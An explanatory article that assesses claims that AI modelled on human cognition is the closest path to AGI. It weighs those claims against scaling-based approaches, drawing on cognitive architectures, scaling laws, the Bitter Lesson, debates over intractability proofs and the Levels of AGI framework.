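# Claims that AI modelled on human cognition is the closest step toward AGI, and how they are assessed

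## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, such as learning, remembering, reasoning, planning and using language. Researchers disagree about its exact definition and how to build it. Some think the way to reach AGI is to model AI on the structure of human cognition, meaning the processes by which people perceive, remember, learn and decide. The main alternative is to give general learning methods more and more computing power and data, which is how companies made chatbots such as ChatGPT. Supporters of the cognition-based approach often also say that their own system is the closest anyone has come to AGI.

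Peter Voss, who runs a twelve-person company called Aigo, makes this claim in full. *The Secret is Out*, his roadmap for the company, starts from a theory of intelligence that he drew from five years of research in psychology, neuroscience, the theory of knowledge and computer science. He says that the networks behind today's chatbots "cannot achieve AGI" because they lack abilities that true intelligence requires, above all the ability to check new knowledge and integrate it as they receive it. He believes his own approach, which he calls Cognitive AI, can meet every requirement. An earlier paper, Voss and Jovanović's *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), called Cognitive AI the "clearest, and most definitive and direct path to AGI".

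The claim has three parts. The design claim is that the system is based on human cognition. The causal claim is that this makes the system more general than it would otherwise be. The forecast is that the system is therefore closer to AGI than its rivals.

The three claims need different evidence. Anyone with access to the program can check the design claim against what psychologists know about people. Testing the causal claim requires comparing the system with a version that lacks the human-like part, because the system's success may come from something ordinary, such as good training data. The forecast also depends on facts about everyone else's systems.

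The forecast is the easiest of these claims to get wrong, because "closest" is a comparison that depends partly on future progress. Suppose a team has a program that can handle 10 kinds of task out of 100. They add a memory modelled on human memory, and the program now handles 20. Their design and causal claims are both true. But if a rival with no interest in psychology has a program that handles 60, the team is not in the lead today. The team could still be closest if the rival's method will stall at 70 while theirs keeps improving, but the jump from 10 to 20 is not evidence of that, and they would need separate reasons to expect the stall. "Closest" then means "with the least work left to do", which nobody can measure because nobody has yet reached AGI. Voss's version is a forecast of this kind. He expects to reach adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months if he can add about 50 people.

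The systems that such AI is compared with also change over time. Voss and Jovanović wrote in *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) that ChatGPT and other famous systems of the day had no clear path to AGI, and that none was claimed for them. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, so their statements don't settle the matter either.

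Supporters of the cognition-based route also compete with one another. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* that the founders of Sapient Intelligence, a start-up with a brain-inspired reasoning network, are confident that their model will be the first to reach AGI. In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company that compares its design to the layers of the neocortex (the outer sheet of the brain), announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". Aigo, Sapient and Integral AI all appeal to the human mind or brain, but at most one of them can be the closest to AGI, so that appeal alone can't decide which one is.

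### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried about machines that could run a war economy without people. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems might be modelled on the human brain but didn't have to be, and that they didn't have to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people in jobs like running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

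The term caught on by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't in love with it, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. (Voss counts himself among the people who coined the term; Goertzel gives the credit to Legg.)

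The book's definition differs from Gubrud's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, quotes both. The book defines an AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solving complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learning to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. A machine that could do any job in a factory or a military headquarters but had no self-understanding would meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

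Usage has become even looser since. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026 that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Researchers have proposed many rival measures, but none is generally accepted. So anyone who calls a system the closest to AGI has to say which definition they are using.

### Language models, scaling and cognitive architectures

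The systems Voss rejects are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number that training can change. The network predicts the next word in a huge quantity of text, and the training program adjusts those numbers to reduce its errors. Developers then usually train it further on people's feedback and on particular tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks predicting words is a special skill, because a network has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar to do it well.

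Scaling means improving a network by making it bigger and giving it more data and computing power, rather than by redesigning it around a theory of the mind. GPT-6 Astra is a current example. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 processors (GPUs) in its largest training run so far.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, and the system has to work out the goal for itself. Benchmarks are useful because they can score systems with completely different designs on the same scale. But a score only reflects performance on the tasks included. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warns against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

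Much of the vocabulary of the cognition-based route is older than LLMs. A cognitive model is an explicit account of how people do something, often written as a program. Lewis (1999), in *Cognitive modeling, symbolic*, describes the classic kind as a theory of human cognition that is also a working program. For instance, a model of how people remember lists of words has to store and recall such lists. Its behaviour predicts which words people will forget and how long they will take to recall the others, and psychologists can test those predictions on people.

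A model like this covers one task or one family of tasks, whereas a cognitive architecture is meant to model the whole mind, using the same fixed set of memories, processes and control rules for every task. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares it to the architecture of a building, where the floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while the furniture and the people change. In the mind, the memory stores are fixed and their contents change. Researchers build models for particular tasks inside the architecture and are not supposed to alter it for each new task.

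Soar and ACT-R are two well-known architectures. Soar centres on searching through possible steps towards a solution, while ACT-R is mainly meant to explain psychological data. An ACT-R model does well when it makes the same mistakes as people and takes as long as they do. This matters for the claim about AGI because matching human behaviour is a different goal from building a machine that can do as many things as possible, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

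### Four meanings of "based on human cognition"

People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- The makers build the system from a psychological theory of the mind. ACT-R's memories and rules reflect assumptions that its developers took from psychology experiments.
- The makers lay the system out like the brain. Sapient's network has two interacting parts, modelled loosely on the brain's mix of slow, deliberate thought and fast reactions.
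- The makers train the system on records of human behaviour. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on the choices people made in psychology experiments.
- The makers design the system to learn as children and animals do. Aigo's staff teach their system with examples and exercises that roughly follow a child's development from the age of three.

A system can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others. Centaur, for example, began as an ordinary LLM and wasn't given a brain-like structure or trained to learn as a child does. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026) sorts AGI projects by what they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, the set of cognitive functions, or general principles of rationality. Wang warns that the best way to achieve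 one of these aims is usually a poor way to achieve the others. Evidence that a system fits one description also doesn't show that it fits another, so a company that shows its network has a brain-like layout hasn't shown that the network learns like a child.

Some of these descriptions also fit the rivals, which is a further problem for the claim. Text is a record of human behaviour, and every LLM learns from text. Wang lists ChatGPT as an example of the attempt to reproduce human behaviour. Learning like an animal can be an equally loose idea. Roytburg uses almost those words for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes decisions, gets feedback and adjusts to rewards and penalties, and developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to LLMs. If such loose similarities are enough, then GPT-6 Astra is also based on human cognition and the contrast disappears. To keep the contrast,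 someone making the claim has to mean something narrower, such as a specific psychological theory, a specific feature of the brain's layout, or a course of learning that resembles a child's.

Even a narrow meaning allows many different designs, which can't all be equally good copies of one mind. In The Conversation's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research*, the developers of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma cite a count of nearly 50 active cognitive architectures, and they admit that the number raises awkward questions about finding a coherent path to AGI.

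*What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, argues that every approach to AGI is more or less human-inspired, so the question should be "where the similarity lies" rather than whether there is any. Some features of human thought may be accidents of our history with no bearing on intelligence in general. In the paper's view, a designer therefore has to explain why any intelligent system should do a thing the way people do it, and not just observe that people do it that way. The causal claim needs this kind of explanation.

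### Functional and structural resemblance

Two systems resemble each other functionally if they produce the same output from the same input, and structurally if they also reach it by similar internal processes. For example, a child and a pocket calculator that both add 47 and 38 and get 85 resemble each other functionally. The child adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds the tens, while the calculator's circuits combine electrical signals from the key presses. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, pairs mental arithmetic with the abacus, which can also add 47 and 38, as an example of an artefact that appears to do human cognitive work.

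Lewis describes the same distinction as the two ends of a scale. A model at the weak end matches people only in its inputs and outputs, while one at the strong end goes through the same intermediate steps. What the model is made of doesn't matter, so a silicon chip could in principle go through the same steps as a child.

An observer can't tell from correct answers alone which kind of resemblance a system has, but mistakes and timing are more informative. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 75, and may well be slower on sums that need a carry. If a program also gave 75 now and then, and slowed down on the same sums, that would be some evidence that it adds the way the child does. Psychologists also use eye movements, the rate at which people learn, and what people say when they think aloud. None of this is conclusive because, as Lewis notes, infinitely many programs can mimic the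 same behaviour. One remedy is to make a single model account for many tasks with as few changes as possible, since a model that fits one task by luck is unlikely to fit many others.

The definitions of AGI are mostly functional. Gubrud's is about which jobs a machine can take over. Burnell and colleagues state that their framework looks at what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. By that standard, structural resemblance to human cognition does not count in itself. A program that can only add is as narrow as a calculator, even if it adds exactly as a child does and sometimes forgets to carry. A machine that could do everything people can do would qualify as AGI even if none of its internal steps matched a human one.

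The argument infers what a system can do from how closely its structure resembles human cognition. It therefore depends on a causal claim, that working the way humans do is what enables the system to do so many of the things humans do. This isn't true of addition, at least, since a calculator doesn't use a child's method and gets more sums right.

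## Arguments for copying human cognition and for scaling

Arguments for copying human cognition can support different conclusions. Copying is necessary if nobody can build AGI without it, sufficient if a good enough copy would be an AGI, and merely useful if it makes the work quicker or cheaper. Someone who says that only a human-like system can reach AGI has to show that copying is necessary, but a company that borrows one idea from psychology to save computing power only has to show that the idea is useful.

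### The only known general intelligence

The simplest argument has two premises. The human brain is the only system we know of that has general intelligence, and a design that has worked once is a safer bet than one that has never worked. So people who want AGI should copy the brain. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, states the first premise in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He adds that machines have yet to match the brain's efficiency and flexibility. (Brockman, who believes OpenAI has reached AGI, would presumably reject this premise.)

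If the premise is true, general intelligence is physically possible. The premise also gives some support to the claim that copying human cognition is sufficient for general intelligence, since a copy of a brain that was complete in every way that matters would presumably think as generally as a person does. But nobody is building a complete copy. Real projects copy a few features chosen according to a theory of which ones matter, and if the theory is wrong, the resulting system may lack something that general intelligence requires.

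The argument doesn't show that AGI requires copying human cognition, and birds are again the usual example. Before the aeroplane, the only heavier-than-air things that flew under their own power were animals, yet airliners don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* replies that the Wright brothers studied how birds fly, and that many AI developers are trying to achieve human-level intelligence, whereas aeronautical engineers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight. The first point only shows that copying can be useful. The second is stronger, because an engineer who wanted a machine to do everything a bird does, such as landing on a twig, would have more reason to study birds closely. But the engineer could still use any method that produced the same results.

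Wack (2026) makes a related argument by comparing animals' brains. He proposes that vertebrate intelligence comes in four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean), each with its own architecture for producing and spreading feedback signals. On this view, evolution had to reorganise the brain to reach a higher level, because making it bigger was not enough. But brains have to fit inside a body and run on food, and Wack himself gives a large role to the energy that long connections use. Data centres have much looser limits on energy and communication, so size may stop helping at a very different point.

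### Learning from little data and energy

People also learn from much less experience than machines do. Advocates of copying human cognition argue that something in the human mind must explain this, and that a machine with the same feature would learn as efficiently. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the reporter needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the reporter would have driven 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, and Waymo's road mileage is more than 130,000 times that.

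The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager learning to drive has already spent years seeing, moving and watching traffic, with a brain shaped by evolution. But supporters of the cognition-based route can use this too, because they think AI lacks what the brain inherits. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has spent 25 years building models of how people update their beliefs on new evidence. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains are built from the start to model a changing world, predict what their actions will do and choose between them. Mice can do this with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours and with no language. He says scaling starts with a simple way of learning patterns in data, in the hope that everything else will emerge.

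Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher interviewed by Transformer, suggests instead that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. People seem to have inborn biases that help with faces and social decisions, but a machine with those biases would not necessarily be better at predicting how a protein folds. If he is right, copying them would make a machine more efficient at some human tasks without making it more general.

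Inefficient learning is also less of a problem during training than once a machine is at work. Neither Gubrud's definition of AGI nor the one in Goertzel's book limits how much data a developer may use in training, so a company with plenty of data can make up for the inefficiency by using more of it. Some data is scarce, though. Start-ups that train models of the physical world need first-person video of everyday chores, and so little exists that they pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook or wash clothes. Once a machine is at work, AGI requires it to learn quickly, just as a new employee has to learn the filing system quickly however much they already know.

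Energy use mostly affects how much a system costs to run. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts and large AI systems use far more, which is a good reason to look for cheaper designs. But a machine that could do all human cognitive work would still be an AGI even if it were ruinously expensive to run.

### Continual learning and causal models

Another argument starts from what LLMs can't do. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises the findings of a panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in early 2025. The panel found that current designs struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked the structured memory for past events that people have. Developers normally fix an LLM's connection strengths when training ends, so the model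 can use information from a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the network.

A causal model is a person's internal account of what causes what, and it lets them predict the result of an action they have never tried. Tenenbaum thinks the lack of such a model helps explain why LLMs' abilities are so uneven. He reports that in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard math contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

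His main example is a set of experiments in which researchers showed people pictures of stacked toy blocks and asked whether the stack would fall. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with rough, video-game physics. Its answers closely matched people's. The same method predicted their answers to a new question, whether bumping a table would knock off more red or yellow blocks. In a study published in January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave similar tasks to LLMs that could process images. The LLMs could name the blocks' colours but struggled to match people's judgements about whether a stack was stable.

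These experiments measured agreement with people, who are sometimes wrong about whether a tower will fall, so a closer match isn't always more accurate. Schulze Buschoff's study is also nearly two years old, and the LLMs in it are older. The program's ability to answer questions about bumped tables as well as falling towers is better evidence about generality, because it handled the new question without new training, as a person would.

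If all these gaps are real and still open, an LLM of this design isn't an AGI until somebody fills them, but there may be ways to do that without copying human cognition. Murray, in *The promise of NeuroAI*, gives the example of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving object, such as a spacecraft, from unreliable measurements. An electrical engineer discovered it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists adopted it later. Murray also gives an example of the reverse, in which neuroscientists described an attention mechanism before computer scientists rediscovered it and built LLMs around it.

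Murray quotes the neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who thinks the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve. If a problem has only a few good solutions, evolution and engineers may arrive at the same one independently. A successful AI system's resemblance to the brain might then be a result of its success rather than the cause.

### The track record of brain-inspired AI

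The early history of AI is evidence that copying the brain is useful. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as devices that are either on or off and showed that networks of them could do simple logic. Two years later, John von Neumann set out the design of the modern digital computer. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the only paper he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's.

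Overconfident claims also came early. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a brain-inspired program that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. The New York Times called it "the embryo of an electronic computer" that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. By 1971 most AI researchers had moved on to writing rules by hand. In the 1970s, for example, some asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. Interest in brain-like networks has risen and collapsed repeatedly since then. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) quotes a 1989 complaint about "explosive infatuation" with such networks and says the complaint would fit just as well today.

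Every LLM now uses Rosenblatt's basic idea, storing what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Convolutional networks, which made computers much better at recognising images, take their layout from the brain's visual areas. Much of DeepMind's best-known early work also drew heavily on neuroscience and relied on programs that learned by trial and error. Its AlphaZero (2017) beat specialised programs at several board games without studying any human games.

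Also in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. It has little in common with a brain. Earlier language networks were recurrent: they read one word at a time and carried a memory of what came before, roughly as a listener does. A transformer takes in the whole text at once, without a running memory. Each word is tagged with its position, and the network calculates how strongly every word relates to every other. To do this it multiplies two sets of signals together, which would be hard for neurons to do. Dropping the recurrent design also solved a practical problem, which was that the training signal tended to fade or grow uncontrollably as it passed back through a long text.

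The transformer is strong evidence against the view that progress requires following the brain closely, and some supporters of brain-inspired AI admit it. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research combining the two fields. Their co-authors included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Two years later, Zador told the interviewer Paul Middlebrooks that transformers were "almost a counter-example", because they are very unlike anything he expects to find in the brain (Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*).

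Duarte tried to measure the connection between neuroscience and AI by analysing which papers cite which. He found a real and growing link, but a narrow one, because much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks surprisingly little of the machinery of recent AI comes from neuroscience. Two replies listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page rate the influence higher. One points out that people carry ideas between fields without citing them. The other reports a rising number of brain-inspired AI papers and notes parallels between current designs and the brain. Parallels are weaker evidence of influence than a record of who borrowed what, for the reason Gershman gives.

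The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford and has watched neuroscience and AI diverge for almost two decades. According to its summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop cautioned that, although an idea from neuroscience costs little to try out on a computer, experiments on real brains are expensive, and the most powerful AI models don't seem to have needed the recent results of those experiments.

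### Scaling laws

The scaling-based route has a formula behind it. An LLM's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a word is high if the network had given that word a low probability, and developers average it over a large body of text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". As Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recounts, they found that simple equations linked performance to the size of the model, the quantity of data and the amount of computing. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. One common way to write the law for computing is:

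L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computing used in training. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as computing grows.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. If E is 1.5 and the reducible loss starts at 1.0, the total loss falls from 2.50 to 2.39. Another tenfold increase lowers the reducible loss to about 0.79. Halving it from 1.0 to 0.5 takes 2^20 times the original computing, or about a million times as much.

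Supporters of scaling like the law because it makes performance predictable. A company can train some small models, fit a line to their results, and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying for it. Nobody can do that with an untested theory of the mind. But the improvement is expensive, and the formula predicts only loss. Anyone who concludes from it that scaling will produce AGI must also assume that a low enough loss brings all the abilities of a human mind with it.

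Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, disputes that step. He argues that predicting words is not comprehension, and that scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, are observed regularities that could stop holding. By February 2025 he thought pure scaling had failed, and he pointed to made-up facts and basic errors in the newest models. His logical points still stand, but his forecast that the industry would make only mild improvements looks much worse after the advances of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. In 2026, Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

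However, those advances come from more than scaling next-word prediction. Developers now also give LLMs tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming problems and mathematical proofs, and reward correct attempts. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. It is still a general learning method that improves with more computing, so it fits the scaling-based route. But the view Marcus criticizes, that more data and more processors are enough, describes only part of what the companies are doing.

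### The Bitter Lesson and abilities that nobody designed

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scaling in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for instance, the programs that defeated the world champion relied on searching huge numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program in a player's understanding of the game. Building in knowledge tends to help at first, which is why researchers keep doing it, but the gains level off while computers keep getting faster.

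This argument rests on past cases, and the next case could be different. It also weakens the case for some ways of copying people more than others. Sutton was criticizing methods like the doctors' if-then rules, but a learning rule borrowed from the brain can be just as general as other learning rules and benefit just as much from extra computing. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, later turned out to match how the brain's dopamine system learns from rewards.

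Sutton doesn't regard LLMs as a clear example of the approach he argued for. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating human writing rather than from the results of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that also aims to build systems that learn from experience. The Bitter Lesson can therefore count against LLMs as well as against the cognition-based route, because LLMs learn from human knowledge stored in text.

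Tenenbaum complains that supporters of scaling merely hope for everything else to emerge, but they can also answer that some of it already has. A network can reliably predict what follows "47 + 38 =" for any pair of numbers only if it can add. Training a network to predict text can therefore produce abilities that nobody programmed.

Researchers tested a version of this idea in 2022 by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and the model was using it to choose its moves. In a later experiment, researchers trained transformers on driving directions through New York City until their turn-by-turn predictions were almost perfect. But when they reconstructed the map that the models had formed, it was full of impossible streets.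 So training on prediction can produce a model of the world, but good predictions don't guarantee that the world model is right. Checking it requires looking inside the system or testing it on unusual cases.

### The claim that learning human-like cognition is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they can prove mathematically that machine learning won't produce a human-like mind in any reasonable time. If they are right, no amount of scaling that anyone could afford would be enough.

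In a thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect record of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a set length, that behaves roughly as people do.

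The standard for "roughly" is low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. A program that chooses a behaviour at random chooses one in B_s with probability |B_s|/|B|, the share of behaviours that are human-like. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that probability by more than a negligible margin. If 3 of 10 possible behaviours are human-like, it has to choose a human-like one noticeably more than 30% of the time.

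The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that computer scientists already know to be hard. In the hard problem, someone receives a stream of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast, reliable learning method, she could run it on the stream and find out which by checking whether the resulting program beat a coin toss on new questions. But the problem is NP-hard, which means that it has no fast general solution unless a very widely held assumption in computer science is false. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no such learning method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" for a human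 mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the reduction runs it on the hard problem's data. That data can follow any pattern that a computer could generate in a reasonable time, whereas human behaviour is much more orderly. Records of people playing chess, for example, consist almost entirely of legal moves. A method could therefore learn well from human behaviour but fail on the artificial data, in which case the reduction would not work.

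He shows what goes wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. The proof reads the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", so it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection. They learned to do that years ago. The proof would even rule out learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than a fixed shade of grey.

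Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow step-by-step procedures, and some procedures, such as those in cryptography, produce results that no one can learn to predict from examples. Human behaviour might contain enough of these to be unlearnable. But people can hold only a few steps in their heads and do the rest on paper, and learning gets easier if the data includes what they write down. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof doesn't show that learning human-like cognition is infeasible, not that he has proved it feasible. His objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, because the proof draws a conclusion about human behaviour without using any facts about it.

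Even a sound version of the theorem would do little to support the cognition-based route. The theorem covers any learning method, so a brain-inspired network that learned from human data would face the same barrier as an LLM. Van Rooij and colleagues want researchers to use computer models to understand cognition and to stop expecting to replicate it by any method.

Supporters of copying human cognition can use part of Guerzhoy's reply. No learning method is best for every possible problem, so every successful one has built-in assumptions that suit its data. Convolutional networks, for example, did well on photographs partly because their layout suits images. Human cognition is a plausible source of assumptions that suit the human world. This is a good argument that copying it could be useful, though the transformer shows that engineers can find good assumptions elsewhere.

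### Combining the two routes

Many researchers draw on both routes. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and in his own systems he uses LLMs to handle language and a probabilistic program for reasoning. Such a program represents uncertain facts and works out how likely each possibility is.

In one experiment, his team described table-top scenes in words, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and asked people which colour most of the fallen blocks would be if someone bumped the table. An LLM turned each description into code for a simulation, and the team ran the simulation several times and averaged the results. The averages predicted people's answers almost as well as the earlier program had from pictures.

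A newer prototype writes more of its own model of the situation. For example, it might be told that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and asked how strong Sam is. Its LLM proposes factors that could matter, such as strength and effort, and writes a small program that connects them to the results. The team then added facts made up by other participants, for example that one athlete had caught a stomach virus or had just had an energy drink. The prototype extended its program to include these facts, and its judgements were much closer to people's than those of an LLM reasoning in words alone.

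Comparing the system with the LLM alone is the right kind of test for the causal claim, but the result only measures agreement with people on a narrow set of puzzles. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and says that in each area where such models predict people well, scientists wrote at least part of the code that describes the world. He also says the approach is "not nearly as far along" as scaling, and he wants a small fraction of the industry's money spent on trying it at a larger scale.

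Companies are already selling hybrids. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares an LLM to a net that more data can make denser but never free of holes. His start-up, Unreasonable Labs, connects a language model to a structured web of concepts that it can revise, which is how he thinks the human mind works. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet for 3D printing by copying the layered scales of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Both systems may have drawn on decades of published research on butterfly-wing structures, so the example doesn't show that the concept web added anything.

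Hybrid systems weaken the claim that copying human cognition is an alternative to scaling. If Tenenbaum's system worked on every task, its success would be due partly to a theory of human reasoning and partly to a language model that exists because companies scaled it up.

### What researchers expect

The AAAI panel also surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report, AAAI (2025), and 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so relatively few can have had first-hand experience training the largest models. The question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs. It didn't cover what else would be needed, so respondents who expected scaling to fail did not necessarily think that copying human cognition would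 succeed.

The survey predates the advances of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. Later statements from people who have led large AI projects are mixed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose 2012 image-recognition network did much to start the rush to scale, has described 2020 to 2025 as "the age of scaling" and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of system, thinks scaling LLMs will not be enough for human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and trained as a neuroscientist, said in a podcast interview that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation. He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Such an idea could come from the study of the mind or, like the transformer, from engineers working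 on a practical problem.

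## How researchers judge a step toward general intelligence

People who disagree about how to build AGI can still measure progress toward it in the same way. Several groups have proposed methods. One measures how well a system performs and on how many tasks, another how many of an educated adult's mental abilities it has, and a third how efficiently it learns something new. A system can do well by one measure and badly by another.

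### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and then set out Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind scheme that ranks AI systems by performance and generality. Performance means how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality means the range of tasks it can do to that standard. The scheme has five levels of performance:

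- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues use "skilled" to mean having the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

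To count as a "Competent AGI", a system must reach at least the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Excelling at one skill isn't enough. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which reaches the Virtuoso level but only in a narrow domain. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others.

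This ranking is more than three years old, and it was approximate even then because nobody had a standard set of tasks to test the systems on. The word "most" is also imprecise. If the set had 100 tasks, a system that matched skilled adults on 60 of them would be a Competent AGI even if it failed the other 40.

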